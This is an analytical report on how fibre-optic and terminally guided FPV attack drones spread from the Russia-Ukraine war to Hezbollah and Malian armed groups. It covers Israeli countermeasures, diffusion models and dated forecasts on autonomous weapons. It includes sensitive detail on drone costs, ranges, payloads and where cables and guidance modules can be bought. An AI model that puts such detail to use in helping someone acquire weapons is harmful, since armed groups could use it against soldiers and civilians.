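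The drones are cheap and simple. Each costs $300 to $400, according to a military expert close to Hezbollah cited by C4ISRNET. Ynet's *Cheap, lethal and hard to stop* reports that Hezbollah assembles them in workshops in southern Lebanon and adds cameras, landing skids and explosives. Al Ahed claimed that one type could carry at least seven kilograms for 50 kilometres. Israeli officers put the range at 10 to 20 kilometres with about six kilograms, which is more plausible because a small drone also has to lift its cable.

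Hezbollah also had local reasons to want such a weapon. Israeli jamming had defeated many of its radio-controlled drones. The fall of the Assad government in Syria in December 2024 cut an important supply route, and missiles are harder than drones to smuggle in or build. These pressures would have existed without the war in Ukraine, but the war provided a tested weapon that addressed them.

#### Where Hezbollah got the idea

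Nicole Grajewski, who studies relations between Russia and Iran, told RFE/RL that a drone photographed on the border on 19 May looked identical to Russian configurations. She thinks the technology came from Russia, either directly or through Iran. Moscow denies supplying Hezbollah with weapons. According to bne IntelliNews' *Israel's buffer zone in Lebanon won't stop Hezbollah's fibre optic drones*, Russia had the means and the motive, but small-scale home assembly is also possible.

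Yaakov Lappin, an Israeli military analyst, thinks Hezbollah simply copied FPV drones after seeing them work in Ukraine, since every part except the warhead is sold openly. Chinese websites, for example, sell spools that hold up to 30 kilometres of cable. Samuel Bendett, another analyst, told C4ISRNET that Hezbollah's members are teaching themselves, but he also thinks Russian forces probably trained Iranians on some small drones.

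A resemblance between a Lebanese drone and a Russian one is only weak evidence of Russian help, because imitation and a shared supplier also produce similar drones. Suppose the two would match in 90 per cent of cases if Russia had passed on the design, and in 60 per cent if Hezbollah had copied it from video and bought the same Chinese parts. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely beforehand should then raise the chance of Russian help only from 50 to 60 per cent. These percentages are assumptions, but any realistic ones would give a modest increase. Serial numbers, or a component that no shop sells, would be much stronger evidence.

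Whether Hezbollah learned from Russian instructors or from public combat video matters less for the causal question than for diplomacy, because both are products of the war. Al Ahed itself described Hezbollah's drones as improvements on Chinese models used in the Russian-Ukrainian war. There is little support for the idea that Hezbollah began using the cable independently.

#### Israel's response

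Israel had nearly two years of public footage before the first attack. It had reportedly turned down Ukrainian offers to train its soldiers against drones. In May 2026 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had warned of the danger years earlier, and set up a team with an "unlimited budget" to deal with it.

The army began with physical measures, putting up hundreds of thousands of square metres of netting and issuing shotguns and fragmenting ammunition (Diamond, 2026, *Israel’s military and tech industry race to counter Hezbollah’s latest threat*, CNN). It also fitted rifles with computerised sights and tried interceptor drones. Commanders moved Iron Dome air-defence batteries to the border, and these had shot down 27 drones by May. Israeli officials counted 160 drone launches since early March, 90 of them of fibre-optic-guided drones, so Iron Dome had stopped about one in six if the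 two counts cover the same weeks. Iron Beam, Israel's new laser defence, proved ineffective against Hezbollah's FPV drones.

Detection was the main difficulty. A fibre-optic drone sends no radio signal, and a small airframe close to the ground is hard to see on radar, so soldiers often learned of an attack from the sound of the motors. Israel invited private companies to propose sensors that combine sound, cameras, radar and lasers. Its army also attacked the people and workshops behind the drones.

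By late June Hezbollah's drones had killed at least 12 Israeli soldiers, a third of Israel's deaths in Lebanon since March. That month *Defense Ministry reports progress against Hezbollah drones*, in The Jerusalem Post, reported that some new counter-drone systems were already in place. But in mid-August, just after a drone seriously wounded an officer and two soldiers, *Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV drones still threaten troops* (Crissy, 2026) reported that fibre-optic FPVs had become the group's main weapon against Israeli troops since a new ceasefire in April.

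The pace of attacks had fallen by then, and two weeks later the Institute for the Study of War judged the threat "limited for now" in *Hezbollah's FPV Drones Pose an Acute Challenge to Israel* (2026). Israeli strikes on Hezbollah's crews and commanders may explain the decline just as well as any new device. Either way, one of the world's most technically advanced armies did not act on the threat until it had taken casualties itself, although anyone could see the threat online.

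### Comparing the lags

Terminal guidance and interceptor drones also developed during this war, but neither can be traced to it as clearly as the cable can. Missiles and consumer drones had software that holds a target long before the war. Interceptor drones, which ram or explode near other drones, are a natural response for any army that would otherwise have to shoot down cheap drones with expensive missiles.

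| Feature | Appearance in the Ukraine war | First good evidence elsewhere | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV attack drones | Widespread in 2023 | Mali, July 2024 | About one year |
| Fibre-optic drones | Spring 2024 | Mali, June 2025 | About 14 months |
| | | Lebanon, March 2026 | Nearly two years to first use, perhaps much less to acquire |
| Interceptor drones | In use by 2025 | Israel, spring 2026 | About a year |
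| Terminal guidance | 2024, at scale from 2025 | No confirmed use by an armed group | Over two years and still open |

Interceptors spread to governments rather than armed groups, which rarely face mass drone attacks. Ukraine shared its experience directly with some of these governments. It sent advisers to the Gulf states, and Goxho reports that its specialists have also worked with American troops in Jordan. As far as is known, Israel took up interceptors without accepting Ukrainian training. Its lag of about a year is the least precise in the table, because Kostiuk and colleagues describe interceptors as a gradual change in Ukraine's defences between 2022 and 2025 and give no single starting date.

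The three shorter lags are all between one and two years, which is brief compared with those for earlier military innovations. But they measure first use by the quickest adopter, and other navies first copied the carrier and the battleship within about four years. Absorbing a technology into a force takes longer. Hezbollah's reported 100 drone operators could not match the output of one large Ukrainian drone unit, and the FLA's 48 recorded attacks are fewer than Ukrainian crews carry out in a morning.

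### Why the cable may have travelled faster than the software

Fibre-optic cable and terminal guidance both solve the problem of a jammed radio link. The cable has reached at least two armed groups, but terminal guidance is not known with certainty to have reached any. The cable is more practical for an armed group. A spool has an obvious purpose, a buyer can attach it to a drone he already owns, and it works the same way in Lebanon as in Donbas. Guidance software has to run on a particular processor and camera, and the group needs someone who can install and troubleshoot it.

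Ukrainian guidance modules cost $50 to $100, so price is unlikely to be the obstacle. Access matters more, because the makers of the best combat-tested modules sell mainly to their own armies, whereas Chinese websites sell cable to anyone.

The difference in speed could still be partly an illusion, because a cable is visible in a photograph of a wreck, while guidance software can go unnoticed until someone examines the computer.

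Terminal guidance also reached large-scale use in Ukraine about a year later than the cable. Counting from 2025, it has had less time to spread than the cable took to reach Lebanon, but more than the cable took to reach Mali. Two adopters are too few to show how fast either technology normally spreads.

The cable's success may slow the spread of onboard guidance software. A group that can already defeat jamming has less reason to look for a second solution, and in most of the Sahel defenders seldom jam at all. But Associated Press notes that wind or other drones can tangle the cable, and C4ISRNET reports that careless handling easily damages it. A pilot also has to keep flying the drone until it hits. If Israel finds a cheap way to cut or detect the cable, Hezbollah will have the same reason to want onboard guidance that Ukraine and Russia had in 2024.

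The cable probably spread faster among armed groups because it is easier to buy and needs no technical support. How much faster is unknown.

### Separating cause from coincidence

The best single test of the war's influence is whether weapons used elsewhere share features unique to the war. Shared arbitrary features are stronger evidence than shared useful ones, because two groups that face jamming could each think of using a cable. If both also used the same odd bracket for the spool, or repeated the same design mistake, coincidence would be much less likely. Investigators in Ukraine already record such details from Russian wrecks. Similar records from Mali and Lebanon would allow a direct comparison.

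A second kind of evidence comes from specific people who passed on skills and can link a particular group to the war. Mali has the most evidence of this kind. According to allAfrica, a Ukrainian described to CNN how he directs rebel operations remotely, and said that Ukrainians played a part in the capture of Kidal. In 2024 the spokesman for Ukraine's military intelligence said that the rebels at Tinzaouaten had received all the information they needed, though the foreign ministry denied involvement.

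A second carrier is the officer who moved from the FLA to JNIM in 2024, whom ADF names as Hussein Ghulam, a former Malian colonel. Small Wars Journal (2025) also attributes part of JNIM's progress to joint operations and former FLA members. No one has named a comparable carrier for Hezbollah, so the evidence in its case is timing, design and Hezbollah's own newspaper.

The closest thing to an experiment is a comparison with groups that had no contact. The FLA went from its first one-way attack to its first fibre-optic attack in 11 months. JNIM started earlier, in September 2023, and after more than three years there is little sign that it uses the cable. The exception is one sentence in allAfrica's *Sahel*, an October 2025 article, which describes the region's jihadists as equipping themselves with fibre-optic devices but names no attack. The article credits the wars in Libya and the Middle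 East as inspiration, but neither is a likely source of the cable, since the first good evidence of it in Lebanon came five months later.

This comparison supports a Ukrainian effect, but Ukraine helped the FLA because the FLA was fighting Russians. A group that fights Russians is more likely to meet jamming, to attack armoured convoys and to watch videos of other people doing so. The FLA might therefore have adopted the cable early even without teachers. JNIM stopped being a clean comparison when Ghulam joined it in 2024, and the comparison became weaker still when the two groups began to fight together.

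Somalia is a cleaner but less informative comparison. According to ADF, al-Shabaab and the Islamic State's local branch have turned to the Houthis in Yemen for help. The Houthis gained their experience in a different war. Al-Shabaab's slow progress is consistent with Ukrainian influence having sped up the FLA in Mali, but one group's pace doesn't show how fast the FLA would have moved on its own.

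Better evidence would come from groups that had no Ukrainian contact but resemble the FLA in enemy, terrain and money. If several of them adopted fibre-optic drones at about the same time as the FLA, open video and Chinese shops would explain the FLA's adoption better than instructors would. Instructors would be the better explanation if the other groups lagged by years.

### What the data leave out

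Analysts see attacks that someone films, reports or survives, but they miss failed launches, reconnaissance flights in remote places and weapons held in reserve. During Hezbollah's ceasefire, up to 15 months of preparation left almost no public evidence of FPVs, which shows how much these gaps can distort a measured lag. Israel repeatedly reported strikes on drone factories during those months, but none of the reports mentioned fibre.

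The counts also differ widely. A research centre linked to Iran's broadcasting union listed 73 Hezbollah attacks with "diving quadcopters" between 19 March and 25 April alone, while Crissy gives a little over 70 claimed attacks with explosive drones from March to mid-August. Long War Journal notes that Hezbollah has not used one term consistently, so anyone counting its claims has to guess which attacks used FPVs. ADF reports nearly 60 insurgent drone attacks across Africa in 2025, while ACLED's figures, as Noude reported them, give about 80 for JNIM alone. Because the trend depends on the database used, it cannot support a precise estimate of how much of the spread the war caused.

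Footage creates the opposite error, because it can overstate what a group has learned. A video of a drone hitting a tank shows that somebody flew one drone well, but not who flew it, how many drones missed, or whether the group could do it again. The pilot could be a foreign specialist, and the group could have received the drone ready-made. Groups also choose what to publish, and Hezbollah uses its clips to lower Israeli morale. Copied footage, or an old clip with a new caption, can make a group appear to have a skill it lacks.

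### How far the war moved the dates

The war's share of the spread varies so much between weapons that a single figure would mislead. The war probably did little to spread drones that drop bombs, since armed groups had already used them for years. These drones also account for a large part of the recorded attacks. JNIM, which prefers bomb drops, accounts for about 80 per cent of the attacks that ACLED attributes to it and the FLA. The war's influence therefore looks smaller in a count of attacks than in a list of the most advanced methods.

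FPV attack drones would probably have spread anyway, because drone racing had already produced the aircraft, the goggles and some of the pilots. The war gave armed groups a model to copy and, in Mali, instructors. A reasonable guess is that the war brought the use of these drones forward by one to three years.

The war's influence looks greatest on drones guided by fibre-optic cable. Missiles had used fibre guidance for decades, and commercial drones had been cheap since the mid-2010s, yet no armed group is known to have combined the two before Russia did. Without the war, the combination might have come many years later, when another army facing heavy jamming and short of missiles needed it.

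The war has clearly hastened Ukraine's and Russia's use of terminal guidance software. Its effect beyond them is still unproven, because investigators can confirm almost no use of the software outside the war. Kempkey and colleagues take a similar position on AI in general. Their argument depends on AI spreading to armed groups, but they do not try to predict when it will.

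## Forecasting who will have autonomous weapons, and when

A forecast of who will have autonomous weapons needs to specify an event that someone can later check. "Having" them could mean owning one, using one in combat or equipping a whole army with them, and these could happen many years apart.

Past counts of drone owners varied widely with what was being counted. *Unarmed and Dangerous* (2020), from Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone, reports that 95 countries had military drones but only 12 had armed ones. About 60 countries had military drones in 2010, according to Pickrell (2019) in Business Insider. Schwartz and colleagues counted 18 states with armed drones up to 2019, so researchers did not agree on what "armed" meant. Fortune's *These countries have armed drones* (2016) had already noted that the answer depends on the definition, and gave a count of "at least 10".

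Counts of who has armed drones also depend on whether they measure ownership or use. Drone Wars UK's *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022) lists 26 countries that had armed drones of the Reaper and Bayraktar TB2 class in May 2022, though four of them may not have had working drones. Eleven of the other 22 had carried out strikes across a border, and nine had struck targets at home. Vision of Humanity sets a much lower bar for armed groups, counting any that has carried out at least one drone attack. Six had done so by 2018 and 91 by 2023.

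### Four questions with checkable answers

The questions below cover four events in the spread of autonomy. They mostly leave out Russia and Ukraine, which already use terminal guidance.

| Event | Question | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a drone with terminal guidance | By 31 December 2028, will at least 20 states other than Russia and Ukraine have received attack drones that cost under $10,000 and can follow a chosen target after losing their link? | Delivery that the buyer, the maker or an independent inspector confirms |
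| Using one in combat | By 31 December 2028, will an armed group have attacked with such a drone? | A published examination of a wreck that finds guidance software on board |
| Fielding it at scale | By 31 December 2030, will at least three NATO armies have such drones and trained crews in most of their combat brigades, and have updated the drones at least four times in one year? | Official reports or audits that cover crews and updates as well as purchases |
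| Using a weapon that selects its own targets | By 31 December 2028, will a state other than Russia or Ukraine have attacked people or vehicles with a drone whose software picked the particular target from camera images, without a person's approval? | An admission by the user, or a published investigation of wreckage or code |

The price limit excludes missiles and expensive drones that could already follow a target long before this war. The mention of camera images excludes older weapons that home on radar signals and have for decades attacked without anyone approving each target.

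The fourth question is the easiest to dispute. If another state carried out a strike like Russia's on Zaporizhzhia, where people chose the site and software picked the object, the strike would count only because the question doesn't require software to choose the site as well.

The evidence rules also delay the answers. Activists say drones that can strike targets independently have already been used in combat in a few places but are not in wide use, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A government that has used one may deny it, and the wreckage may burn, so some of these events will happen well before anyone can prove them.

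### Event-history models: which actors adopt

An event-history model estimates each actor's chance of adopting in a given year, provided it has not adopted already. One common version is:

ln(h / (1 − h)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

h is the chance of adopting that year, and h / (1 − h) is the odds. The term a sets the odds for an actor with no special characteristics, and it can change from year to year as prices fall. Each x is a characteristic of the actor in that year, such as facing a serious threat or training with a practised user, and each b is how much that characteristic changes the logarithm of the odds. The chance that an actor has still not adopted after several years is the product of 1 − h for each of those years.

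Suppose an ordinary state has a 4 per cent chance of adopting autonomous weapons each year. Its chance over five years is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18 per cent. If a serious threat doubles the odds, the yearly chance rises to 7.7 per cent and the five-year chance to 33 per cent. If training with Ukrainians then triples the threatened state's odds, the figures become 20 and 67 per cent. The multipliers are invented to show how small yearly differences add up.

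The method also uses data on actors that never adopt, since every year without adoption counts as evidence. It lets each actor's characteristics change over time, which Horowitz's study of suicide bombing did not do.

Researchers have collected the data for such models of drones in general. In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) compiled the first systematic data set on the spread of drones, to test whether countries' interests or their capacity better explained who adopted them. Horowitz and colleagues later tracked the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019.

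The later study found that a country's type of government began to affect whether it acquired armed drones only after China started exporting them, so someone who fitted a model to the data up to 2010 would have missed the effect. A similar change could occur with guidance software if a large maker began selling combat-tested modules to anyone, as Chinese websites already sell fibre-optic cable.

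There is too little data to model the spread of guidance software itself. The CNAS data set records transfers of military drones of every size, but it ends on 1 September 2023, before terminal guidance came into wide use. Even a current list of transfers would not show which drones buyers later fitted with guidance modules.

### The Bass curve: how many adopt by a given date

The Bass curve ignores differences between actors and forecasts only the number of adopters. Frank Bass, an American marketing professor, published it in 1969 to predict first purchases of household goods such as refrigerators. The equation is:

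dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

N is the number of actors that have adopted so far, t is time in years, and dN/dt is the number of new adopters per year. M is the number that will eventually adopt, so M − N is the number that have yet to adopt. The coefficient p is the yearly chance that an actor adopts without influence from earlier adopters. q measures how strongly earlier adopters influence the rest, and its effect grows with N/M, the share that has already adopted.

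If 50 states will eventually adopt, p is 0.02 and q is 0.30, one state adopts per year at the start. The rate rises to just over four a year when 25 have adopted, then falls to about one and a half when 45 have, because few states remain. This produces the S-shaped curve that Horowitz describes for military innovations.

Combat demonstration would mainly raise p. A commander can watch footage of a guided drone destroying a tank in Donbas without meeting anyone who uses one. Transfer would mainly raise q, since each new adopter can sell drones, train others or share data. The two effects overlap because earlier adopters also produce the footage, so a forecaster with only yearly totals could not separate them reliably.

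The equation also treats all adopters as equally influential. But suicide bombing spread mostly through Hezbollah and al-Qaeda, and others will learn nothing from a country that keeps its guided drones in storage.

### A worked case

The Bass equation has an exact solution. The time until half the eventual adopters have acquired the weapon is:

ln(2 + q/p) / (p + q)

With p = 0.02 and q = 0.30, q/p is 15, and ln(17)/0.32 gives about 8.9 years. The table compares this with faster cases and adds five years for absorption, the low end of this report's earlier estimate for a peacetime army that builds its own iteration system. The rates are illustrative because too few actors have adopted onboard guidance to estimate real ones.

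| Case | p | q | Half have acquired it after | Half have absorbed it after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.02 | 0.30 | 8.9 years | 13.9 years |
| Stronger demonstration | 0.03 | 0.30 | 7.5 years | 12.5 years |
| Stronger transfer | 0.02 | 0.45 | 6.8 years | 11.8 years |
| Both | 0.03 | 0.45 | 5.9 years | 10.9 years |

Raising both rates by 50 percent leaves q/p unchanged and cuts the acquisition time by a third. The total falls by only about a fifth, from 13.9 to 10.9 years, because the absorption time does not change. If absorption takes ten years, the total falls by about a sixth.

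Transfer saves more time than demonstration in this table, but demonstration saves more for the earliest adopters, who have few others to learn from. The first tenth acquire the weapon after 3.2 years with the starting values, 2.4 years with stronger demonstration and 2.7 years with stronger transfer. If the war in Ukraine speeds adoption mainly through publicity, its effect on later foreign users should therefore understate its effect on the first few.

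Slower absorption could also cancel this gain. If the faster pace of change in Ukraine makes the weapon harder for newcomers to keep current, absorption might take eight years instead of five. The total would then be 13.9 years again, even though everyone had acquired the weapon three years earlier. No one has measured absorption times for guided drones, so whether the war speeds up competent use overall is less certain than whether it speeds up purchases.

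### What could bend the curve

#### The end of the war

A ceasefire in Ukraine would probably slow the improvement of guided drones and speed up their export. Manufacturers on both sides would lose most of their combat feedback and many of their orders, leaving them with spare capacity and a strong reason to sell abroad. Smaller navies bought surplus British aircraft carriers after 1945 in a similar way. Experienced crews could also go abroad as instructors or hired operators. In the model, p might fall while q rose. More countries could then own guided drones that were gradually becoming obsolete.

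#### Countermeasures

Better defences could raise or lower adoption. Heavier jamming makes onboard guidance more attractive. Cheap interceptors, netting or lasers that stop any small drone would reduce the value of both guided and piloted drones, and some actors would no longer want them. The Bass curve can represent this drop in demand only if M changes, but the equation treats M as fixed.

#### The Geneva decision

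On 21 November 2026, UN-backed talks in Geneva ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, without settling whether its rules would be binding. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. About 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International.

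ABC News reports that the convention's members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a text. Before the meeting, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed formal negotiations on a rulebook, but members did not agree to hold them. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the outcome a "significant achievement".

The talks are unlikely to change the answer to any question that closes in 2028, because even if the members agree on binding rules by then, governments would still have to ratify them. The rules would probably not cover terminal guidance, since a person chooses the target. They would mainly affect M for fully autonomous weapons, because countries that support a ban might never adopt these weapons, but three of the most likely early users are resisting one.

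If a ban looked likely, some governments might field autonomous weapons before it took effect, or describe them as supervised. An agreed definition would at least help forecasters, who now have to write their own.

#### The US Autonomous Warfare Command

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new American command for drones and robots on 30 September 2026. He argued that the lesson of Ukraine was the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A four-star officer would lead the command, which would handle both buying and operations and have some of the powers of a separate armed service. Hegseth also wants to move money and decisions closer to front-line units, and each military department is introducing career paths for operators of autonomous systems. Each service will also set up a component command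 (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

On paper, this plan tackles the organisational obstacles that slowed earlier American drone programmes. It creates new career paths, which take years to produce experienced leaders but are hard for the next administration to ignore once people have started on them.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a 30 November memo that sets deadlines outsiders can check. The Pentagon plans to consult Congress on the command's powers by 31 December 2026, send President Donald Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and begin operations by 1 October 2027. A new unified command needs a law. If Congress does not pass one, Hegseth can, according to the memo, delegate the powers he already has, which would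 probably give the command less control over budgets.

The milestone for October 2027 is initial operational capability, which usually means that a headquarters can start work. A more informative test would be whether a brigade that reports a fault in its drones in 2028 receives a corrected version within a few weeks. Success would shorten absorption in the United States. It could also raise q, because large American orders would lower prices for allies and give them a model to copy.

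### Signs to watch

Some signs are much better evidence of capability than others. The right-hand column lists events that look similar but prove less.

| Actor | Stronger sign | Weaker look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| States | Units receive several drone updates a year and report faults directly to makers | A contract that promises updates |
| States | Drone operators have permanent careers and can reach senior rank | A short training course |
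| States | Engineers retrain guidance software on footage from the region where the army expects to fight | Access to Ukrainian data |
| States | Commanders drop the rule that a person must approve each target | A minister calls a drone "autonomous" |
| Armed groups | Investigators find a guidance computer and software in a wreck | A video in which a drone appears to "lock on" |
| Armed groups | Drones without cables keep hitting targets under heavy jamming | One hit on an undefended base |
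| Armed groups | Wrecks from two groups share an unusual part or design mistake | The drones look alike |
| Armed groups | The group replaces lost drones and pilots within weeks | One large attack |

Export data give an early indication of which states will have autonomous weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* finds that countries are producing and exporting these weapons at much higher rates than before. It also finds that better guidance and engines are making one-way attack drones more like short-range missiles. Analysts who count drones and missiles separately could therefore count the same weapon twice or miss it.

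Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026) is a useful model for settling questions about ownership. It is a running list, updated in November 2026, that summarizes the evidence for each country. But it covers only medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones, which are large and reusable. A forecaster would need a similar list for small guided drones, which are harder to track because there are so many types and a cheap module can convert an ordinary drone into a guided one.

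### Published forecasts of autonomy

Published forecasts of autonomous weapons are mostly conditional or undated. Kempkey and colleagues judge that if AI reaches smaller states and armed groups, skills and technology from war zones are likely to raise the success rate of attempts at catastrophic terrorism in the near term, and highly likely to do so as AI advances. These terms come from a probability scale that British intelligence uses, and here they describe how likely the success rate is to rise, not by how much.

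Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) identified narrow AI, which is built for a single task, as the kind most likely to affect armed forces over the following two decades. Guidance software fits that description well. His scenarios for how quickly narrow AI would spread were conditional.

People building the systems give more specific forecasts. Danylo Tsvok, for example, estimates three to five years for a network of coordinated smart weapons. Steckler reports that in January 2026 the chief executive of The Fourth Law, which sells guidance modules, called the state of drone swarming "overstated". That judgement deserves some weight because the executive has a commercial interest in optimism.

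### How earlier drone forecasts fared

Forecasts from 2014 are now old enough to check. Tucker (2014), in *Every Country Will Have Armed Drones Within 10 Years*, quoted the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who expected drones to be everywhere within ten years, once countries like China began exporting them. China did export them, followed by Turkey, but by March 2025 only 48 states, about a quarter of the UN's members, operated armed MALE drones. *Armed Drone Proliferation*, a reprint of Drone Wars UK's count by the British peace group Salisbury CND, adds that Turkey was the first supplier to 23 of the 48. Molloy reports a much looser total of 118 countries, which is still well short of all countries.

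Two other experts in the same article were more careful. Sam Brannen of CSIS said that every country could have access to a Predator-like drone within five years, and to heavier models within five to ten. He may have been right, but it is almost impossible to check whether a country "could have access" to a drone. The forecast that has held up best came from Mary Cummings, a Duke University professor and former fighter pilot. She agreed that most countries could have armed drones within ten years but thought it premature to say they would, because of the cost and the ground equipment involved.

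In *Armed and Dangerous?*, a RAND report from the same period, Davis, McNerney and colleagues instead expected that only a few rich, technologically advanced countries would develop long-range armed drones, and that others would often find aircraft or other weapons a better buy. They were largely right about who would develop such drones, but many countries bought them. They also judged that reusable drones would be easy to shoot down and useful mainly to states that controlled the air, which later wars have largely confirmed.

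Their forecast for small drones was better still. They expected short-range models to spread because of their civilian uses, and thought better electronics might have a large impact on infantry combat. But they thought only a wealthy, advanced military power could make small aircraft that found and attacked targets on their own. Russia is a major military power, so they named a plausible first user, but they overestimated the technical barrier. Russia's self-targeting Molniya began as a garage project and runs on a consumer computer.

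A market forecast from the same year expected Africa and Latin America to be very modest markets for drones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *UAV study*. The forecast may be right about spending, but it would have been a poor guide to drone use, because Mexican cartels and Sahelian groups fight with drones too cheap to add much to the size of the market.

When just over ten countries had armed drones, CNAS also forecast that simple ones would increasingly come within reach of virtually any state and many armed groups. The number of groups that had carried out at least one drone attack rose to 91 by 2023, which supports the forecast, but the forecast included no date or number that could have proved it wrong.

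Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann predicted in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* that drones would not be decisive in wars between states because they were vulnerable to air defences. The prediction still holds fairly well for large drones. Small drones now cause most casualties in Ukraine, but neither side has won the war with them, so whether the prediction holds for small drones depends on what "decisive" means.

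Most of these forecasters had large reusable aircraft in mind, but the biggest change came from small disposable ones. Peter Singer, who wrote a book on robots in war, was an exception in Tucker's article. He expected cheap models alongside expensive ones, and pointed to reports of Hezbollah's booby-trapped drones. Forecasters could also focus on the wrong machines when predicting autonomy. The four questions above cover drones that attack from the air, but software that selects its own targets could spread first in boats, ground robots or interceptors.

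### Few cases and early announcements

Fitting a curve to the first few adopters can give a precise forecast with almost no basis. Drone Wars UK counted 26 countries with armed MALE drones in May 2022 and 48 in March 2025. Assume for simplicity that all adoption comes from imitation (p = 0). If 60 countries will eventually want these drones, an imitation rate q of about 0.58 fits both counts exactly and gives 59 owners by March 2030. If 190 countries will, a q of about 0.27 fits just as well and gives 107 owners by the same date.

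The two counts do not favour either forecast. The forecasts differ because of M, the number the forecaster most wants to know. The top of an S-curve is hard to estimate from early data, and there are even fewer data points for onboard guidance. Two armed groups with fibre-optic drones are too few to estimate a rate for all armed groups.

Event-history models have a related weakness. With ten adopters and eight characteristics, a forecaster can nearly always find some combination that fits the past. It would be safer to use two or three characteristics chosen in advance, such as threat, direct contact with Ukrainian or Russian users, and access to a willing seller. The forecaster should also publish a range of dates and test the model on adoptions that were not used to fit it.

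Announcements make the data worse because they come early and some lead to nothing. Albania signed a contract for three Turkish TB2 drones in December 2022, received them by March 2024 and first flew one publicly that September, according to Drone Wars UK. A data set based on contracts would have recorded Albania as an owner at least a year too early. Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) separates countries already operating armed drones from those that had only signed contracts, such as India, which expected its drones in 2029. The Replicator programme's shortfall suggests that Pentagon announcements should also be counted separately from systems in operation.

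A force can also build capability quietly, as Hezbollah apparently did when it converted its drones to fibre-optic control during the ceasefire. A forecaster should therefore record the dates of announcement, delivery, first use and competent use separately, and leave a date blank when there is no evidence for it.

### Odds for the four questions

These odds are judgements based on the evidence so far, not outputs of either model. They are the odds of a "yes" under the evidence rules, so the odds that the event happens at all are somewhat higher.

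- **At least 20 other states own drones with terminal guidance by the end of 2028: about 75 per cent.** The modules are cheap, and many armies are already buying attack drones. The main doubt is whether enough governments and makers will confirm what the software can do.
- **An armed group uses one in combat by the end of 2028: about 55 per cent.** Terminal guidance has already taken longer to reach armed groups than FPVs or the fibre-optic cable did, and investigators examine few wrecks. Iran could shorten the delay by supplying its allies.
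- **At least three NATO armies field them at scale by the end of 2030: about 15 per cent.** Several could have the drones and crews by then. Updating them four times a year would require changes in purchasing that peacetime armies have rarely managed so quickly.
- **Another state uses a drone that selects its own targets by the end of 2028: about 35 per cent.** The parts are already on sale and several wars could provide the occasion, but governments have good reasons to keep such use secret.

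A supplier willing to sell guidance modules to any customer would raise the first two figures the most. A direct war between Russia and NATO would raise the third more, because armies under attack adopt new methods faster. A single well-preserved wreck could change the fourth the most.
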